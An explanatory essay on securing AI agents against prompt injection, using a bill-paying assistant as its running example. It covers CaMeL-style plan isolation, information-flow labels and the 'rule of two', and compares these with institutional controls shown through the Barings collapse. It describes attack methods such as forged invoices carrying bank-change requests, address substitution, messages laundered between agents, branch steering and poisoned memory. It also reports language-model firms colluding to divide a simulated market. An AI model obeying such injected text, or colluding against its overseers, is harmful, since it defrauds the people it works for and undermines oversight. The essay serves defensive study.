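These tests are too different to rank the models. The two results for Opus 4.6 show how much the setting matters, and an assistant that works through a browser is closer to the setting with the worse result. Repeated attempts also raise the risk. If each attempt had an independent 0.1% chance of success, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once, even without learning from earlier ones.

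*The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) reports that soon after the score of 0 out of 720, the security researcher Johann Rehberger designed an attack for the same Claude Code feature. It succeeded roughly 60 to 80% of the time in a small sample. The two results are compatible because the firm ran a fixed set of scenarios, while Rehberger looked for an attack that those scenarios had left out, as a fraudster after a company's bank account would.

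Standard tests are also becoming too easy to be informative. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) says the company's latest models have saturated the commonly used tests, so OpenAI trained a model to search for new attacks and used it to find weaknesses before release. In September, Anthropic called Mythos 5.1 its most robust model yet on an external benchmark of indirect injection. But *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from PromptArmor, which sells AI security services, reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider.

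### The confused deputy

The programmer Norm Hardy described the confused deputy in 1988 with the example of a compiler (a program that translates code) on a commercial time-sharing computer. The compiler had permission to write to a system directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the file that held the billing records, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote it. The user had no right to change the billing records, but the operating system allowed the write because it checked only the compiler's rights.

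Suppose a fraudster sends the bill-paying assistant an invoice in the name of an approved supplier. In a note on the invoice, the fraudster claims that the supplier has changed banks and asks for the records to be updated before payment. The fraudster can't log in to the company's or the bank's systems, but the assistant can. If it updates the record and pays, each system receives a valid request from a known program.

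The company could fix the earlier case, in which a clerk asked for a contract summary, by passing the clerk's identity along with the request. This does not work for the false invoice. The manager did ask the assistant to pay the bills, so the request carries the right identity. The fraudster influences the payment only through data and never requests anything from the bank or the records system. To catch this, software has to track which data influenced which action.

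### Labels that follow the data

Information-flow control is a set of methods, dating from the 1970s, for tracking data as programs use it. Software gives each piece of data a secrecy label, which records who may learn it, and an integrity label, which records who could have influenced it. The software uses these labels to block secret data from reaching people who may not read it, and to prevent untrusted data from determining decisions that require a trusted source.

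The labels have to spread, because a program constantly makes new data out of old. If the assistant computes a value v from the inputs x₁ to xₙ, then:

readers(v) = readers(x₁) ∩ … ∩ readers(xₙ)

sources(v) = sources(x₁) ∪ … ∪ sources(xₙ)

A result's label lists the sources of all its inputs and permits only readers who may read every input. Suppose the assistant drafts a reply to a supplier using that supplier's invoice and a competitor's price list. The supplier may not read the price list, so the mail software refuses to send the draft. Paraphrasing the prices doesn't change this, because the software checks the labels without interpreting the wording.

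Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, describe a case where a model extracts an address from an untrusted email. The address stays untrusted even though the company's own software produced it. In their mathematical model of agents, they guarantee that changing untrusted data cannot affect a value that tests as trusted.

If the company applied such labels strictly, the assistant could not pay anyone, because the amount on an invoice comes from a stranger. Even the account number in the company's own records becomes untrusted once the assistant looks it up under a name taken from an email. The company needs exceptions, and Zhou and Zhang describe two kinds. Endorsement lets less trusted data influence a protected decision, for example when the amount on an invoice matches the purchase order. Declassification releases restricted data under a policy, for example by letting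 a supplier see its own payment history.

An exception is only as safe as the rule about who may make it. Zhou and Zhang distinguish evidence from authority. The company's supplier records can be evidence of the account details for a supplier the assistant may already pay. If the writer of a document asks the assistant to send something to an additional recipient, the writer is proposing new authority. The document's relevance to the task does not entitle its writer to grant that authority.

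### CaMeL plans before it reads

The best-known system for applying these ideas to agents is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It builds on a design that Willison proposed in 2023 with two language models. A privileged model can direct the tools but never sees untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools. For the bill-paying assistant, CaMeL would work roughly as follows:

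1. The manager asks the assistant to pay this month's invoices from approved suppliers. The privileged model turns this request into a short program before anything has opened an invoice.
2. The program fetches the invoices and stores them in variables whose contents the privileged model never sees.
3. The quarantined model reads each invoice and fills in fixed fields for the supplier, amount and date.
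4. An interpreter, which is ordinary software that runs the program line by line, keeps labels on every value. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes these as a record of where the value came from and who may read it.
5. The program looks up the supplier's account in the company's records and calls the payment tool. Before the call goes through, the interpreter compares the labels with the company's policies. It then makes the payment, refuses it or asks a person.

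Suppose the false invoice contains an instruction to update the supplier's bank details. Even if the instruction completely deceives the quarantined model, the model can only fill in a supplier, an amount and a date. The program has no step that changes bank details, and nothing in the invoice can add one.

Willison's original design had the first three steps but not the labels, and Debenedetti and colleagues found a flaw in it. If a user asks the agent to send a document to an address in meeting notes, hostile text in the notes can make the quarantined model return an attacker's address instead. The agent then follows the original plan but sends the document to the wrong person. With labels, the interpreter can trace the address to the notes and prompt the user before sending anything to an unknown recipient.

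Splitting the work can also help with privacy. Extracting an amount from an invoice is easier than planning, so a small quarantined model could do it on the company's own computer. The provider of the larger model would then see the manager's request but not the invoices. However, somebody has to write and update the policies, and Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge that users may tire of the remaining questions.

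### What CaMeL stops and which tasks it loses

AgentDojo, the benchmark used to test Progent, contains 97 ordinary tasks and 35 attack goals in simulated office, banking, messaging and travel software. Researchers plant hostile instructions in the data that the tools return, then count how often an attack reaches its goal and how many ordinary tasks the agent still completes. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, adapted it for teams in which one agent assigns work to two to four specialists. They ran 949 attacks against each model in each of three setups:

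| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

The researchers left out CaMeL's label policies, so these results measure only the protection from fixing the plan in advance. That protection is large for the two most vulnerable models, which account for nearly all of the 12.9% average. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without CaMeL, so its results can't show whether CaMeL protects it. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against treating this resistance as general immunity, because stronger attacks that adapt to their target have succeeded against every leading model in a large public competition.

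The few attacks that got past CaMeL all used the same gap. One agent correctly treated outside text as data, but the coordinating agent then copied it into a message to another specialist agent, whose planner took the whole message as a request from its user. A company could create this gap by having one agent summarize invoices and another make payments based on the summary. Anthropic describes a similar risk, that an agent may trust another agent's output more than raw data because it seems to come from its own side.

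Multi-CaMeL closes the gap by sending instructions and data between agents separately. Its interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and the receiving planner never sees the data. This works for agents arranged in a hierarchy, where each agent takes requests from a single superior. Peters-Gill and colleagues have not extended it to agents that share a memory or communicate as peers.

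On 112 tasks from AssetOpsBench, a benchmark about maintaining industrial equipment, putting CaMeL in each agent lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points. For the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the average drop was 13.4 points. Multi-CaMeL lowered the rate by a further 3.2 points on average, and by 0.85 points for those two models.

Most of the lost tasks needed a step that the agent could identify only after reading something. An invoice might refer to a contract for the hourly rate. An ordinary agent would open the contract, but a CaMeL program can do so only if its plan already allowed for that step. In other cases, a specialist could not find data for the requested period and returned data for a nearby one, and the program used it anyway. A company could lose money that way even without an attacker. Some designers openly accept the loss of flexibility.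 *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Willison, 2025) covers a paper whose designs deliberately prevent agents from solving arbitrary tasks.

Planning in advance is much harder when an agent works by looking at a screen and clicking. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write out what to do in each situation the screen might show. These plans averaged 41.1 tool calls and 39.7 branches, compared with 4.9 and 3.7 in AgentDojo. The system was then tested on 109 computer tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed without isolation. It completed 57% of them in at least one of five attempts, and 28% on a single attempt. The single-attempt figure is the relevant one for payments, since a company would not want its assistant to try a transfer five times.

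Foerster and colleagues also adapted Fides, a system that consults the planner again after every step but hides the tools' results from it. Their adaptation completed about as many tasks as their version of CaMeL, but it added 29.6 times the undefended agent's processing, compared with 1.88 times for CaMeL. SPIDES, another system in Zhou and Zhang's survey, carries labels from the parts of a web page to the agent's typing and clicking.

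Garby, Gordon and Sands also found a flaw in how the existing CaMeL software tracks labels, and multi-CaMeL inherits it. Suppose a program sets "hold payment" to "no", then changes it to "yes" only if an email says that the goods arrived damaged. If the email does not mention damage, the program never runs the line that changes the value. The "no" keeps its trusted label, although the email in effect determined it. The software can therefore label a value as trusted when untrusted data influenced it, even if the underlying design is sound.

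### Separating three properties

A company that buys a finished agent usually cannot rebuild it around CaMeL, but it can follow a rule from Willison that requires no access to the agent's code. An attacker can steal data through an agent that has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate externally. Willison calls this combination the lethal trifecta and advises users to avoid it entirely rather than rely on products that claim to detect attacks.

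Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) broadens the third property to include changing anything, as well as communicating. The rule allows an agent at most two of the three properties in one session. If the agent needs all three, a person must supervise it or some other reliable check must be in place. The broader wording matters for the bill-paying assistant, because paying a fraudster loses money without revealing any private data.

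The company could give up any one of the three:

- **Untrusted content.** The assistant reads only invoices from verified senders. This removes most strangers but not a criminal who has taken over a supplier's mailbox.
- **Private data and sensitive systems.** The assistant extracts figures from invoices in a session with no access to the supplier records or the bank.
- **Outside effects.** The assistant prepares the payments, and a person releases them.

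It could also use two sessions, one to read the invoices and another to pay them. The paying session should receive only fixed fields, such as a supplier number and an amount, because a free-text summary would carry the untrusted content into it. Saved notes can also undo the separation. Anthropic warns that hostile text in an agent's stored memory is loaded again every time the agent starts, so a new session is free of that text only if the stored memory is free of it.

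Some products now let users remove one of the properties. Lockdown Mode, which OpenAI released for ChatGPT in June 2026, limits outgoing requests that could carry private data to an attacker. OpenAI says injected text may still affect the accuracy of ChatGPT's answers. Willison praised the feature for using fixed rules instead of another model's judgment. But he inferred from its existence that ChatGPT's default settings do not robustly protect against a determined attacker.

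Meta describes its rule as a supplement to least privilege. The rule covers only the worst consequences of prompt injection and doesn't address an agent's own mistakes. An agent can also formally comply with the rule even if its human supervisor confirms all warnings without reading them.

### False information and permitted choices

None of these defenses stops an outsider from lying. Foerster and colleagues call an attack "branch steering" when false information leads an agent down a path its plan already contains. For example, the bill-paying program might pay overdue invoices at once and hold the others for a weekly review. A sender who falsely marks an invoice as overdue gets it paid without review and doesn't have to inject any instruction. The researchers tried to catch false information on web pages by comparing the displayed page with its underlying code, and by asking a second model.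 Their test attacks got past both checks. Stricter settings also raised more false alarms on ordinary tasks.

Limiting the form of an answer does not help if the answer controls too much. Zhou and Zhang describe a workflow that checks with a source whether a draft is approved for release and accepts only "yes" or "no". One word is too short to contain a hostile instruction, but it can still determine whether confidential data leaves the organization. If the quarantined model reads "approved by your finance director" on an invoice, it can truthfully report that the invoice contains those words. The program should get the approval from the company's own records, where the director would have entered it.

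Labels record where information came from, not whether it is true. Most invoices from strangers are accurate, and an employee can mistype an account number in the trusted records. To catch a false amount, the company can compare the invoice with the purchase order and the warehouse's delivery record, neither of which the sender controls. An invoice for six hours of legal advice has no delivery record, so somebody who dealt with the lawyer has to confirm the hours.

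## How institutions limit people whose minds they cannot read

Before the company had a bill-paying assistant, an accounts clerk checked invoices against purchase orders and sent the payments. The company had interviewed the clerk and telephoned two former employers, but it could not learn from this whether the clerk would steal after falling into debt three years later, or believe a forged letter about a supplier's new bank account. It hired the clerk anyway and limited what one clerk could do. Most of these limits are older than computers, and they guard against different failures.

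### Acting in the company's name

Agency law decides when one person's acts bind another. When a clerk acts for a company, lawyers call the clerk the agent, a use of the word much older than AI, and the company the principal. The clerk's actual authority is whatever the company has granted. Some of it is express, such as a letter that lets the clerk order office supplies for up to $500. Some is implied, since a person who may order supplies may presumably also arrange their delivery. A clerk who exceeds this authority may have to compensate the company for any resulting loss.

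The stationery supplier has never seen the letter, and the doctrine of apparent authority protects outsiders in this position. If the company's own conduct leads the supplier to believe, reasonably, that the clerk may place a $2,000 order, the company has to pay for it. The company might, for example, have given the clerk a certain job title or paid similar orders for years without complaint. The clerk's own assurance isn't enough. In *Freeman & Lockyer v Buckhurst Park Properties*, an English case from 1964, a director acted as managing director of a property company. The board had never appointed him to the post, but it knew what he was doing and let him continue. When the company refused to pay the architects he had hired, the Court of Appeal ruled that the contract bound the company.

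If a company limits what a clerk may buy but doesn't tell the supplier, it has a claim against the clerk for exceeding the limit but may still have to pay the supplier. This matters most when the clerk leaves. If the company dismisses the clerk on Monday and tells nobody outside, it may still owe for paper the clerk orders on Tuesday.

Authority can also pass down a chain. Outer Temple Chambers (2022) quotes articles of association (a UK company's internal rules) that let directors delegate their powers, permit further delegation, and later revoke or change any delegation. But a director cannot delegate the duties of the office or escape responsibility by taking no active part in the company.

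An organization's founding rules also limit what the organization itself can do. An act outside those rules is ultra vires, Latin for "beyond the powers". In 1875, the House of Lords considered a company whose founding document let it make and sell railway carriages, but whose directors had agreed to finance a railway in Belgium. The Lords held the contract void and said that even unanimous approval by the shareholders could not have made it valid. The rule protected people who had invested in a carriage maker from having their money spent on a foreign railway.

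Outsiders could lose a contract they had made in good faith if it exceeded the other party's legal powers. In 1991, the House of Lords ruled that English local councils had no power to trade interest-rate swaps (contracts to exchange interest payments), which made banks' swaps with councils void. UK statutes have since removed most of this risk for outsiders dealing with ordinary companies. An outsider who deals in good faith can usually enforce the contract, and the directors answer to the company for exceeding its powers.

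### Limits on money and information

A signing limit sets how much money a person can commit, based on their rank. A clerk might sign for up to $1,000 and a manager for up to $50,000, while anything larger needs two directors' signatures. This caps the loss from a single mistake or theft. Like the assistant's $5,000 cap, it does not limit the number of payments. People split large orders to stay under it, so auditors look for clusters of payments at or just below the limit.

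An earmarked budget limits what the money can be spent on. If the company sets aside $40,000 for repairs, the clerk may not spend what is left over on furniture, even if that seems sensible. The people who approved the budget keep control of its priorities. Legislatures control governments in the same way, but a government can get around this control by finding money elsewhere. In the 1980s, the US Congress cut off military aid to the Contras, a rebel force in Nicaragua. White House staff secretly kept the Contras supplied, partly with unappropriated money from arms sales to Iran.

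Need-to-know access applies least privilege to information. Even a senior employee sees only what a current task requires, so a leak reveals less. But people who each have only part of the information may miss a pattern that would be clear if they combined it. The 9/11 Commission found that US agencies had failed to share what they knew, and it partly blamed the need-to-know culture.

### Separation of duties and audit

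Separation of duties divides a transaction among several people so that nobody can both take money and hide the loss. At a company, for example, a purchasing manager approves new suppliers, the warehouse confirms deliveries, a clerk pays, and a bookkeeper compares the bank statement with the ledger. *Not Just One Man*, a case study of the collapse of Barings Bank, compares a lack of separation to letting a cashier deposit the day's takings without anyone checking them against the till. IIA Australia, an institute for internal auditors, adds that a person who controls both sides of a transaction can falsify the reports, which undermines every other control.

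Dividing duties among several people helps only to the extent that they act independently. Suppose, for illustration, that 2% of employees would commit fraud if they had the chance. If a fraud requires both a clerk and a bookkeeper, and they decide independently, the chance that both are willing is 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.04%. If the bookkeeper reports to the clerk and would go along with a dishonest order half the time, the chance is 0.02 × 0.5, or 1%, which is 25 times as high.

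An audit examines what has already happened, usually by sample. Suppose the clerk pays 4,800 invoices a year and an auditor checks 60 at random. If one payment in a hundred is false, the chance that the sample includes at least one false payment is 1 − 0.99⁶⁰, or about 45%. If the clerk steals only once, the chance is 60 in 4,800, or 1.25%. Random samples are therefore better at catching repeated theft than a single large theft, which is why auditors also check the largest payments and those to new suppliers. Not knowing which invoices the auditor will choose may deter the clerk from some thefts. But an auditor can usually only report a problem, and somebody else has to fix it.

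### Police patrols and fire alarms

In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984), the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz described two ways the US Congress supervises federal agencies. In a "police patrol", Congress examines a sample of an agency's work on its own initiative, through hearings, studies and field visits, to find violations and discourage others. With "fire alarms", it sets up rules and procedures that let citizens and interest groups examine an agency's decisions, challenge them, and seek a remedy from the agency, the courts or Congress. Congress can then wait until somebody complains. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that critics who thought Congress put little effort into oversight had noticed only the police patrols.

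McCubbins and Schwartz argued that legislators have good reasons to prefer alarms to patrols. On patrol, legislators spend time on conduct nobody objects to, and they miss many violations because they examine only a sample. Alarms direct their attention to the violations voters care about, and the people who complain do much of the work of finding them. McCubbins and Schwartz thought alarms might also serve the public better, because laws are often vague and complaints help settle what they require in a particular case.

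The company relies on both. Its auditor patrols, and a supplier who calls about an unpaid invoice raises an alarm. But a supplier the clerk has paid twice has less reason to call, and one the clerk invented will never call. An alarm works only if the injured party notices the loss and reaches somebody able and willing to act. The company needs the patrol for losses that nobody outside would notice.

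### How much an institution needs to see

None of these tools makes the clerk's mind easier to read. How much that matters depends on a person's relationship to the system, according to Danzig (2022), in *Machines, Bureaucracies, and Markets as Artificial Intelligences*. Danzig distinguishes four:

- **Subjects** are the people a system assesses, such as taxpayers. They rarely care how the office works. They resent it when an office that knows them only as entries on a form misjudges them, so it helps them more if the office understands them than if they understand the office.
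- **Users** employ a system for their own ends and tolerate a great deal of opacity, as drivers do with an automatic gearbox.
- **Partners** combine a system's output with their own judgment, so they have to know its strengths and weaknesses. People with complicated business before a bureaucracy often hire a lawyer or accountant who does.
- **Overseers** have to establish whether the system is working properly, and opacity is a serious obstacle for them. Users need trust, Danzig writes, but "distrust is an imperative for oversight."

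At the company, a supplier is a subject of the clerk's decisions, and a salesperson who hands in a hotel bill is a user. The bookkeeper is a partner, and the auditor is an overseer. The manager is both a user and an overseer, because they rely on the clerk's work every day and are also responsible for supervising it. They can easily slip into acting only as a user.

Overseers cannot see everything, so institutions extend trust in stages. Danzig points out that junior officials and soldiers are opaque and change as they gain experience. Their employers train and test them first, but expand their powers mainly based on their record on the job.

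In *on being a black box*, Davies describes the terms on which a person or unit escapes close inspection. Managers of anything complicated have to treat parts of it as black boxes, watching only the inputs and outputs, because following every step in between would take too much time. The management theory Davies draws on treats this as a bargain in which the unit gains autonomy and accepts accountability for its results. A building inspector, for example, can make decisions without being second-guessed, but no one is interested in the inspector's explanations. The bargain also exposes people to bad luck, because a decision that is one of hundreds for the organization may be a large part of one person's career. Some units are "muddy boxes", which managers usually leave closed but occasionally open.

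Judging a unit by its results works only if someone outside the unit measures them. A person whose career depends on the results also has a strong reason to hide bad ones.

Schliesser (2026), in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, argues that governments both manage and produce opacity. A process has "Humphreys opacity" when the person responsible for it cannot follow, in time to act, the steps from a known input to a useful output. A ruler cannot be everywhere, so he appoints officials. He learns more about the population from their records, but he cannot follow all of their work. The state therefore adds specialists to monitor and audit the officials, and the specialists' procedures are also opaque. Diminishing returns limit how many such layers are worth adding. On this view, governing well has, since the eighteenth century, partly meant managing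 ignorance, including ignorance that the government itself has caused. Courts and science have a special status because the state relies on them to settle disputed facts, even though they are slow and costly.

A commenter on the essay, D. S. Battistoli, replied that a bureaucracy's opacity need not be permanent. A ruler can send an auditor afterward to find out why officials acted as they did, even if some of them lie or forget. Schliesser welcomed the point. The timing of the audit is then very important, because an explanation does not help if nobody asks for it until the money is gone.

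### Barings Bank

Barings was a London merchant bank more than 230 years old. It collapsed on February 26, 1995, after Nick Leeson, who ran its Singapore futures subsidiary, lost more than twice the bank's capital. The Board of Banking Supervision published the findings of the official inquiry that July in its *Report into the collapse of Barings Bank* (1995).

Leeson's formal authority was narrow. He could carry out clients' orders and trade for the bank only by arbitrage. When the same Japanese futures contract (a commitment to buy or sell at a set price on a later date) cost slightly more in Osaka than in Singapore, he could buy in Singapore and sell in Osaka at the same moment. The two positions canceled out, so a fall in the market would cost the bank very little. He never had authority to sell options, which can expose the seller to unlimited losses.

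UK law also required banks to notify the Bank of England before taking on exposures above 25% of their capital. An official there informally exempted Barings in 1993 and, as The Independent reported, did not withdraw the exemption until February 1, 1995. The inquiry could not determine whether the delay contributed to Barings' collapse.

When the subsidiary began trading in July 1992, Leeson ran both the trading and the back office, which confirms trades, records them and settles the payments. Brown and Steenbeek explain in *Doubling* that Barings saw no need to separate the two because the subsidiary would only execute orders that other Barings companies placed for their clients. This soon stopped being true, but Leeson kept both jobs. Many Japanese clients set up their own trading in Singapore, Barings began to trade more with its own money, and by early 1993 Leeson was handling those trades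 as well.

On July 3, 1992, two days after the Singapore exchange admitted the subsidiary, Leeson opened account 88888. Traders commonly keep an error account for small mistakes. Within days, he had the software changed so that the daily reports to London left this one out. He made unauthorized trades in it, credited profits to the accounts that London saw and left the losses in 88888. As head of the back office, he could also order its staff to record trades that had never happened. *Not Just One Man* gives the inquiry's figures, in millions of pounds:

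| Period | Profit Leeson reported | Actual loss | Total loss to date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 8.8 | 21 | 23 |
| 1994 | 28.5 | 185 | 208 |
| January and February 1995 | 18.6 | 619 | 827 |

The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995) adds that closing the remaining positions brought the loss to £927 million. The group's recorded capital was about £350 million.

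Leeson's results were among the best in the bank, so he had apparently kept his side of the bargain that Davies describes, but he also recorded those results himself. Even honest results would have been misleading for a while because of how he traded. Brown and Steenbeek studied daily exchange data and his final weeks of trading, and concluded that he increased his bets as prices fell, trying to win back his losses. A simple version of this strategy is to bet £1 on a fair coin, double the stake after every loss, and stop at the first win or after ten losses in a row. Of the 1,024 equally likely sequences of ten tosses, 1,023 end with a gain of £1 and one ends with a loss of £1,023. The average gain is zero, but a manager who judged by results would probably see a long run of gains before the loss. Until October 1993, Leeson had always recovered his losses.

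In August 1994, Barings' internal auditors reported "an excessive concentration of powers" and recommended that Leeson stop supervising the back office, signing checks, and signing off the reconciliations with the exchange and the bank. Simon Jones, a regional manager, told them that Leeson would give up all of these duties immediately, but Leeson kept them all. Years later, Jones said in court that he had been too busy to act on the report because a superior had told him to concentrate on another office, according to The Independent's *I should have stopped Leeson, admits Barings director*.

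Meanwhile, Barings' London office kept sending money to Singapore. Kenneth Clarke, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, summarized the inquiry's findings to the UK Parliament (Hansard, 1995). Nobody independent checked the Singapore office's requests for funds or matched them to known trades. Managers generally believed they were lending the money to clients, but did not ask why they had apparently lent more than £300 million against collateral of only about £31 million. The credit committee never formally reviewed the loans. Throughout 1994, nobody at Barings accepted responsibility for Leeson's activities.

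Some people in London were worried. *Errors that let Leeson ruin bank* (Gleeson and Eisenhammer, 1995), which draws on confidential documents prepared for Barings' administrators, reports that the amount Barings could not reconcile in its books grew from £22 million at the end of 1993 to £306 million on February 24, 1995. The group treasurer was due to question Leeson in Singapore in October 1994, but Leeson arranged at the last minute to be in London. In November the treasurer suggested another visit, but he did not go until February.

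On January 5, 1995, the exchange also asked about a $100 million discrepancy in the margin payments (deposits against possible losses) on account 88888, as The Independent reported. It did not get a proper explanation, so on January 11 an official wrote to Jones, the manager who had not acted on the audit. When the exchange brought up the size of Leeson's trades, senior managers replied that Barings had enough money to back them, according to the National Library Board's *Collapse of Barings*. Outside checks were rare or ineffective. Lord Eatwell, an opposition politician, complained in a debate recorded in Hansard that there had been no site visit to Barings in three years, and the subsidiary's auditor for 1994 had judged its controls satisfactory.

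The managers who should have questioned Leeson's profits also stood to gain from them. The Reserve Bank of Australia notes that Barings' draft accounts for 1994 showed a profit of £102 million after an equal amount had gone into the bonus pool. Brown and Steenbeek cite other researchers' suggestion that managers may have known about Leeson's positions and let him raise his bets because they saw no other hope of avoiding disaster. The inquiry blamed incompetence and confusion. Under either explanation, the people responsible for enforcing the limits had little ability or little incentive to do so.

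It is less clear how much the missing separation of duties mattered by itself. The inquiry called separation fundamental to any system of control. But in a later case against the subsidiary's former auditors, summarized in Maitland Chambers' *Barings Plc (In Liquidation) v Coopers & Lybrand (2003)*, the court found that one person usually ran both offices at small Singapore brokers, and that in 1992 and 1993 this raised the risk only slightly. The court still blamed Barings' managers, finding that reasonable diligence by the subsidiary's part-time finance director would have prevented or exposed the fraud, and that by the end of April 1994 London's payments were allowing it to continue. Barings could have obtained an independent check by setting up a separate back office or by comparing the requests for money with the clients' accounts in London, but it did neither.

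The exchange independently enforced one limit by demanding its margin in cash. Leeson's false entries reduced the demands for a time, but on February 23 Barings could not pay. The exchange lost no money, but the limit took effect too late for Barings. Brown and Steenbeek report that if someone had stopped Leeson at the end of January, the loss would have been about a quarter as large and the bank could probably have survived it.

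Leeson fled Singapore that night, and his colleagues found account 88888 the next day without needing his cooperation or any insight into his motives. *Baring Securities had full details of Leeson trades, says Singapore report* describes a finding by Singapore's inspectors that another Barings company had been receiving the margin details for all the subsidiary's trades daily.

An English court later disqualified three of the bank's directors from managing companies for four to six years. The University of Zurich's *Directors’ Duties* quotes the judge's rule that directors may delegate tasks and trust their subordinates to a reasonable extent, but still have a duty to supervise them. The judge described the deputy chairman's conduct as "non-management".

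## How far the comparison with institutions carries over to AI

Several writers want to control AI systems with institutional tools like those that Barings neglected. But institutions developed these tools for people, who fear dismissal, need time to do damage and cannot be copied. Some of the tools depend on these facts more than others do.

### An assistant on probation

Organizations usually approve a machine by testing it against a specification before it enters service, then check it mainly for wear. Danzig thinks this is not enough for a system that keeps evolving and meets situations nobody predicted, and would treat it like a junior official. Its supervisors would widen or withdraw its authority based on its record, and would never regard the approval as final.

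The company could start by having the bill-paying assistant prepare payments for the bookkeeper to release. It might later let the assistant pay regular suppliers up to $500 each, and then up to $5,000. If the assistant makes 3,000 payments without a false one, its rate of false payments is probably below 0.1%, because at that rate it would have only about a 5% chance of making none. At 400 invoices a month, this test takes seven and a half months. A hundred companies of the same size using the same model could pool their results and finish in three days, but they couldn't pool results this way to test a human clerk.

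The pooled record is evidence only about invoices like those already paid, and only about one version of the model. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026), an article on AI in US federal agencies, proposes a "material-model-change trigger", which would specify when an update changes a system so much that an agency has to repeat the legal process for adopting a rule. A company could use the same idea to return a substantially changed assistant to the $500 limit. Otherwise the new version would keep the old version's higher limit, like a new clerk inheriting the previous clerk's signing authority.

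In October 2026, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, compared advanced models to powerful employees. Constantin (2026), in *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised*, reports that Nadella wants companies to treat every such model as an insider risk, because any capable actor with access to important systems can make mistakes or come under an attacker's control, even without malice. RUSI's *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, a commentary from a British security think tank, defines an insider more narrowly, as a person who betrays trust. Nadella's version fits the bill-paying assistant better, because an attacker can use a forged invoice to make the assistant harm the company without the assistant betraying anyone.

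Many of the remedies are familiar from managing staff, such as establishing identity, limiting privileges and logging activity. *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (Nadella, 2026) adds an emergency brake that lets an authorized person stop a model in the middle of a task. Nadella also warns that a company using one opaque model to watch another can end up with "nested black boxes", and therefore wants the controls on what a model can reach to sit outside the model. A company that buys AI from a supplier should still keep authority over it.

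### Trusting the arrangement more than its parts

Drexler, whose 2015 proposals restricted what an opaque system could learn, later suggested organizing AI systems as an "open agency", in which some models propose plans and others criticize and compare them. Separate agents carry out the chosen plan in small steps, each with a budget and a schedule, while other systems monitor the results. For the company's bills, one model could draft the week's payments, a second could check them for errors, the bookkeeper could choose which payments to release, and a simple program could send only those.

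Drexler argues in *Framework for a Hypercapable World* that a group of AI systems organized like an institution can be trustworthy even if no single part of it is. Organizations that divided and reviewed the work have sent people to the Moon in spacecraft that nobody understood completely. Drexler expects AI to fit roles in such organizations better than people do, since people bring personal ambitions to their jobs. A system with a limited task also has little reason to gather resources, because finishing on budget means using less. To guard against collusion, Drexler proposes giving the parts opposing roles, different training and restricted communication.

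These are arguments about design, and Drexler offers no test of a complete agency. He accepts that a system pursuing an unlimited goal would tend to acquire resources and might get around its constraints, but thinks developers can avoid building high-level AI that way. Dividing the roles is also not enough to prevent collusion. Drexler notes that large, highly capable models could fill any or all of the roles, and if one model fills them all, the critic may share the planner's mistakes. He considers the approach best for complex projects and accepts single agents for narrow, fast tasks such as driving. A company might consult several models before adding a supplier, but probably wouldn't for a $60 stationery bill.

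*Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules that work through incentives. Its "governance graph" lists the standings an agent can have, such as active, fined or suspended, and the conduct that changes them. Software outside the agents monitors their actions and messages and applies the consequences. The researchers borrow a distinction from the study of human institutions, in which a norm states what someone must do and a rule adds an "or else", the consequence of not doing it. In their view, training and prompts give a model only norms, which it may override when it has something to gain.

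If u is an agent's payoff from an action and S is the sanction attached to that action, the institution changes the payoff to:

u′ = u − S

An agent does better by obeying a rule when the sanction for breaking it is larger than the most the agent could gain. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) tested this approach in a companion paper, also titled *Institutional AI*, using a simulated Cournot market, where firms decide how much to produce and prices fall as total output rises. Earlier research had found that language models running such firms tend to divide the market among themselves instead of competing. The experiment compared no governance, a written ban on collusion in the models' prompts, and a published governance graph that software enforced during the simulation. The researchers measured collusion by how far each firm specialized and how concentrated the market became. The enforced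 graph reduced collusion compared with both other conditions.

The experiment supports enforcing a rule rather than only stating it, which matches the earlier evidence on payment ceilings and prompts. But the simulated firms were pursuing profit, which a penalty could reduce, whereas the bill-paying assistant has no earnings or money of its own to lose.

### Why punishment loses most of its force

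The condition on the sanction also assumes that every violation comes to light. If only a fraction d of violations do, a sanction has to satisfy:

S > gain / d

In the earlier example of a random audit, a clerk who stole once had a 1.25% chance of being in the auditor's sample. To deter a theft of $900, the sanction would therefore have to be more than 80 times the gain, or more than $72,000. Losing a job and a reputation could easily cost a clerk that much. Nobody knows what an equivalent loss would be for an AI assistant.

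Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge that AI systems may have no reliable counterpart to the moral commitments, emotions and concern for reputation that make people follow norms. Their proposal therefore relies only on formal sanctions. Ghoroghi (2026) points out in *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* that such sanctions affect an agent's choices only if the agent values what the institution controls. The threat of suspension, for example, will not improve the behavior of an assistant that is indifferent to being suspended.

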